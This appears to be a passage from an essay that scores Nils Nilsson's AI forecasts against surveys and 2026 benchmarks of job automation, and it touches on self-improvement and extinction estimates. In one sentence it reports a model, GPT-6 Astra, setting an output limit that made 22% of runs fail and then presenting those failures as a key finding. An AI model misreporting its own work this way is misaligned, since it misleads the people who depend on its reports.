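| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011, 35 people | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
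| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | – | 2040–2050 | 2075 |

Nilsson's median is at the late end of Müller and Bostrom's range. Since "most" could mean 51%, their threshold is probably lower than his, and he may have agreed with their respondents about the median date. His 90% date is 25 years after theirs, so he thought it more likely than they did that the work would take a very long time.

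### Why a question about jobs gets later dates

Later surveys show how much the wording can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Most of them forecast when machines would beat human workers at every task, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The rest forecast when machines would beat human workers in every occupation, and the times for the same probabilities rose to 20 and 122 years.

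An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation, and a gap of 77 years between the two events is hardly plausible. The answers about single jobs are inconsistent in the same way. Respondents put the automation of their own job, AI researcher, between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied, even though "every task" includes all of a researcher's tasks.

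The gap remained in October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. For every task, the forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047; for every occupation, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people also had to give dates for four specific jobs and then name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The second difference seems the likelier cause, because people who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them.

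Nilsson's question was about jobs, so the same effect may have pushed his dates later than those of colleagues who were thinking about abilities. The effect was probably weaker in his case, because his threshold leaves out the hardest fifth of jobs. Kruel's question also pushed dates earlier in one respect, because he fixed the probabilities and asked for years, which produces earlier dates than fixing the years and asking for probabilities. In 2023 the median wait for machines that could do every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second.

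AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people report the task forecasts far more often, so readers comparing Nilsson with "the experts" will usually see the earlier set of dates. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap of 2023 but wrongly attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions", to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues had asked about every task, so their gap does not show how people would date a threshold like Nilsson's.

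A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 also used occupations, but only non-physical ones. AI had to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, with 2050 as the median year if they did. With the other 20% included, the chance reaches 50% in the later 2050s, a little after Nilsson's date. The panel's threshold requires no robots but sets a much higher standard for quality. Its forecasts may be too late, however. The median expert expected the best AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

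### Speed, extinction and safety work

Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to improve itself to "massive superhuman intelligence". Nilsson answered 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Machine learning researchers have since been far more doubtful. Their median estimate in both 2016 and 2023 was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level.

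He put the probability of human extinction from badly done AI at 0.01% during this century, and added, "Beyond that, who knows?" He was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons, and expected global warming to do more harm than AI. Other interviewees gave similarly low figures. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous, and Paul Cohen said "near zero". In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

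Even so, Nilsson wanted safety work to start at once, with slightly more money than it had, rising to "vastly" more as general AI came closer. This is consistent with his low estimate, because a 0.01% chance of killing seven billion people, roughly the population in 2011, amounts to 700,000 expected deaths.

Some LessWrong readers thought that the 0.01% extinction figure fitted badly with Nilsson's other figures. Multiplying his 90% chance of reaching the threshold by 2100 by his 90% chance of superhuman AI within five years of that gives an 81% chance of superhuman AI this century, ignoring the few cases where the five years run past 2100. Dividing 0.01% by 81% gives about a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction if superhuman AI arrives, which is very small for machines that might surpass humans within days.

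One possible explanation is that Nilsson expected people to build such machines well. Kruel had defined "badly done" AI as a self-modifying general AI that nobody has proved safe. If only 1% of superhuman systems were badly done, the risk from each of those would be about 1 in 80, which is not a strange figure. But Kruel had asked for the probability of extinction given badly done AI. If Nilsson was answering that question, his figure of 1 in 10,000 already assumed the AI was badly done, and this explanation fails.

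He may also have meant something modest by "superhuman". He said he was using his employment test as the measure, and that test stops at 100% of jobs. A system that went from doing 80% of jobs to doing all of them would be extremely useful, but it wouldn't necessarily have the goal or the power to harm people. One LessWrong reader defended him along these lines, arguing that machines built to automate production would be less likely to wipe out humanity than machines built to be mentally superior. This reading explains his low estimate of the chance of extinction but not the speed he forecast, because a system that needed new robots for the remaining jobs could hardly get them within days.

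A related weakness of his plan for safety work is that it depends on people noticing when general AI is getting close. But when Kruel asked for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years, Nilsson said he didn't think there was a single one. He expected many technologies, each with its own milestones. If the last step then took only days, most of the safety work would have to be finished before anyone was sure it was urgent.

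Nilsson thought the work of Andrew Ng, Geoff Hinton and Jeff Hawkins was "on the right track". They were modeling how the neocortex learns, using what he called deep Bayes networks. In his book he had noted that nobody had yet used these models of the cortex for anything beyond perception, and he wondered whether such a model could control a robot.

Nilsson introduced all of these answers as "maybe hasty", and they read as if he had thought about jobs for decades but much less about extinction. The dates for the 80% threshold deserve the most weight, because he had designed that measure himself and the dates agree with his earlier writing.

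## What the record shows by December 2026

AI cannot yet do 80% of human jobs, by any reasonable count. Of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list, it can probably do between one and five acceptably. Nobody seems to have run the employment test as he described it, so this estimate is based on tests that resemble parts of it. Most of those tests cover computer work.

### Screen work

OpenAI's GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, with 44. Industry experts compare a model's work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a professional's work from the same brief. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon after the test came out, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted. One likely reason is that GDPval gives the model a self-contained assignment, while an employee also has to work out what the assignment is, track down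 missing figures and answer for the result.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it has 240 real projects in 23 fields, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

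That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, though part of it came about because the center's testers gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Nilsson's test would allow this, since people use tools and get feedback too. The choice of projects is a bigger limitation for his purposes, because many involve 3D design, animation, architecture or audio, and few of his 22 jobs do.

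Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested the models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded them by the standards they would apply to an employee, so that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of an experiment's runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The 65% average slightly understates the models' ability, because the testers had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee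 standard.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The gains came on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and models did worse on work that called for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

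A model with a time horizon of, say, 24 hours can't necessarily do three working days of any job. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. The models still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

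Simulated workdays are closer to a real job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in nine-hour days with changing duties and company rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If failures were independent from day to day, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time.

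### From tasks to jobs

Nilsson's score counts whole jobs, so the tasks a machine can't do matter more than its average performance. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from British civil service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in these estimates, while profession and grade together accounted for only 4.0%. Because most of the variation is within roles, a machine can do a large share of the work but few whole jobs.

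These are AI models' opinions of what AI can do, and Ledingham and colleagues cite a study in which average scores differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. The pattern within roles is probably more reliable than any overall level.

Employers also need to know where a machine will fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to use than a stronger one whose failures nobody can foresee. When failures are unpredictable, a person has to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved. METR's headline figure is based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for most jobs unless the machine could identify which half it had got wrong.

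### Physical work

There is much less evidence about physical work. Anthropic mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% on RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls two simulated robot arms. It is striking that a general language model can do this at all, but a simulator leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn grippers, wet floors and people in the way.

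A demonstration with a real robot would be better evidence, though it might show only that the robot can do a task once, under conditions its makers chose. For the employment test, the robot would have to work full shifts for weeks in buildings it had not seen, with nobody operating it remotely. Prunty and colleagues list perceiving and acting in natural, visually complex surroundings among the abilities that remain fragile in otherwise capable systems. Factories automate a lot of packing and assembly, but mostly by arranging the production line around the machine. A worker who could work only on such a line would not be much use elsewhere.

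### Programmer, paralegal, cleaner

The case for counting the programmer is fairly strong. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, tried it on every practical task they could think of, and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Anthropic reports that its new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. But Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports weaker results on private code licensed from real companies, where a model has to learn unfamiliar conventions and cannot have seen the solution online. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test had only ten tasks, and the figure is probably already too low because Anthropic has since released a better model. A programmer in the narrow sense, who turns other people's designs into code, is also easier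 to replace than a developer who has to decide what to build.

A paralegal drafts documents, checks references, keeps files in order and tracks deadlines. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a legal test with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Its graders check every deliverable against the source documents for invented content, which matters because one invented citation can spoil a filing. Much of a paralegal's other work is office routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that the best model completed 43.33% of the human resources tasks on AutomationBench, which puts an agent in a small simulated company and grades only the records it leaves behind. Human resources is a different field, but people in it handle records in similar ways.

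The paralegal is a borderline case, and a weaker one than the programmer. Lawyers already check paralegals' work, so the machine wouldn't need to be faultless. But the unseen chores that Casilli described are a large part of the job, and a test made of separate assignments is likely to miss them.

A housekeeping cleaner makes beds, scrubs bathrooms, restocks supplies and decides whether paper on the floor is rubbish. If a room required 30 handling steps and a robot got each step right 99% of the time, it would still make a mistake in 26% of rooms, or about four in a day of 15 rooms, unless it noticed and tried again. A simulated score of 64.9% is far short of that reliability, so housekeeping cleaner does not count as a job machines can do.

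The same reasoning gives a rough count for the whole list:

| Can AI do the job acceptably? | Jobs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | proofreader | 1 |
| Arguably | computer programmer; geographer; paralegal; receptionist | 4 |
| Not yet | the other 17 | 17 |

The proofreader is included because the job consists almost entirely of reading and correcting text. Financial examiners and procurement engineers also work mostly at a screen, but they have to question people, inspect things and negotiate. Another judge could easily classify two or three of these jobs differently. The range of one to five jobs is 5–23% of the list, and the threshold is 18 jobs. Even a judge who credited AI with every screen job and every face-to-face or mixed job would reach only 59%.

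### The three dates

Nilsson's first forecast, a 10% chance by 2030, isn't due for another four years. The threshold is still unmet, as he thought most likely, but this is only weak evidence about how good the forecast was. His figures imply about an 8% chance that it would have been met by now, and so a 92% chance that it wouldn't. Someone who had put the chance of it being met by now at 30% would have given 70% to the same outcome, so the evidence favours Nilsson over that person by only 1.3 to 1.

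If AI reaches the threshold before the end of 2030, Nilsson's 10% will have been too low, and a forecast of 50% will have been better because it gave the outcome five times the probability. That would not refute Nilsson's forecast, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

A forecaster today has good reason to go above the 2–5% that Nilsson's figures imply for 2027–2030. Scores on freelance projects have risen very fast, and the software half of the problem could be largely solved by then. Hong and colleagues recount that when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, the AI failed all of the tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. However, the threshold also requires AI to do physical jobs, so the date depends mainly on robots, about which we currently have the least evidence.

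The most prominent short-timeline forecasts of late 2026 use targets other than Nilsson's employment test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

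Legg's system would not need hands, and AI research is only one occupation. Beating top experts, however, is a much higher standard of quality than Nilsson's. All of these forecasts could come true in 2027 even if no robot on sale could do most of the world's dishwashing. Superhuman researchers might then design better robots quickly, but companies would still need factories to build them.

The forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 cannot be scored yet. Current opinion doesn't settle whether 2050 was a good median. The AI Futures Project's dates are decades earlier, while the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date slightly after 2050 for a demanding standard that excludes physical work.

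### General systems and the "right track"

Nilsson was more accurate about what kind of system would succeed. The leading models of 2026 are general, as he had hoped. The same model writes code, fills in forms, edits animations and steers simulated arms, and users give it new jobs by describing them in ordinary language. His 1995 idea of "habile" systems, which would use specialised programs as tools, also fits the agents in the Remote Labor Index, which operate programs such as Blender for 3D modelling and LibreOffice for documents.

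Nilsson was less right about how such a system would get its abilities. He imagined one that would start with a modest set of abilities and learn the rest from people. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pretraining, a network learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Alignment work shapes its behaviour to match what people intend. Most of the learning therefore happens before the system starts its first job. This is closer to Lenat's view that a learner needs a vast stock of knowledge before lessons do much good, although today's models acquire that knowledge through training instead of from people writing it out by hand.

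It is less clear whether AI systems can keep learning on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Learning the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment in one sitting is part of being educable, but a new employee also has to remember what went wrong months earlier. Neither test settles whether a model can do that.

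Nilsson's remark that Ng, Hinton and Hawkins were "on the right track" was half right. Hinton and Ng worked on learning in many-layered neural networks, the kind used in today's models. But Nilsson admired this work as a model of the neocortex, which today's models do not imitate in any detail. By "deep Bayes networks" he probably meant Hinton's deep belief networks, which learned a probability model of their data one layer at a time. Researchers soon replaced them with networks that adjust all their layers together to reduce a single measure of error. Hawkins's more faithful imitation of the cortex has contributed little to current systems.

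### Self-improvement and extinction

Nobody can yet score Nilsson's estimates of how fast AI would go from human-level to superhuman, because AI has not reached human level by his measure, which was based on jobs. But self-improvement seems to have begun before AI reached that level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

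This makes the order of events in Kruel's question look doubtful. AI may become superhuman at research while it still can't clean a hotel room. It would then already be superhuman at research when it passed Nilsson's 80% threshold, and Kruel's question about how many days it would take to get from the threshold to superhuman ability would have no sensible answer.

Nilsson's 0.01% chance of extinction this century is even harder to judge. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that very fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone. Humanity's survival to 2026 doesn't favour either view, because both men expected it. Even survival to 2100 would favour Nilsson's figure over a 5% risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

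### The essay on unemployment

In the mid-2010s Nilsson made another prediction, which is easier to compare with the record. He wrote in *The Future of Work* that automation would bring "continuing structural unemployment", especially among unskilled and insufficiently educated people. Structural unemployment persists because the available workers don't fit the available jobs. Earlier automation had created more jobs than it destroyed, but he believed this time was different because machines could do many of the new jobs too. He expected mid-level professionals such as attorneys, radiologists, stockbrokers and newspaper writers to feel the effects soon.

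So far Nilsson has been wrong about the amount of unemployment. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026), lower than when he wrote. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) found in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that, from early 2023 to mid-2026, occupations with larger increases in the share of work AI could do did not lose employment relative to others.

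He may have been right about who would be affected. In the more exposed occupations, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The fall was concentrated among young people without a college degree, and in office and customer service work, while college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions. Unemployment among the young workers did not rise, so employers seem to have hired fewer of them rather than dismissed those they had. The unemployment rate can miss such a fall in hiring because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work or stayed in education.

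Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change. Their comparison for 2017–2022 shows no such pattern, which supports an AI explanation, but adjusting for each occupation's share of remote work removes up to half of the effect. Studies in the Nordic countries found little effect on young workers. There are also signs of the new work that Nilsson doubted would last. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Nilsson's essay gave no date, so lasting unemployment could still arrive, but after a decade it has not.

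None of this counts against the employment test, which measures only what machines could do. A score of 5–23% would be compatible with low unemployment, since most jobs would still need people. Even a much higher score might be compatible with it for a time if machines were expensive, the law required a human signature, or displaced workers found other jobs. The essay is different because it predicted what employers would do. Nilsson wrote that business people "will not hesitate" to replace workers with cheaper machines, and he made little allowance for a delay between a machine becoming able to do a job and an employer using it for that job.

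Nilsson's attitude to the income problem had also changed since 1984, when he thought people should greet automation enthusiastically. In the essay, he worried about unrest and asked whether an outmoded political system would block the necessary reforms. The reforms he listed included a negative income tax, shorter working weeks and stock ownership by all citizens, so that the public would own the machines and collect the dividends. Stock ownership partly answers Brynjolfsson, because it would give people bargaining power that doesn't depend on their labour. Nilsson did not explain how citizens would acquire the stock from its present owners.
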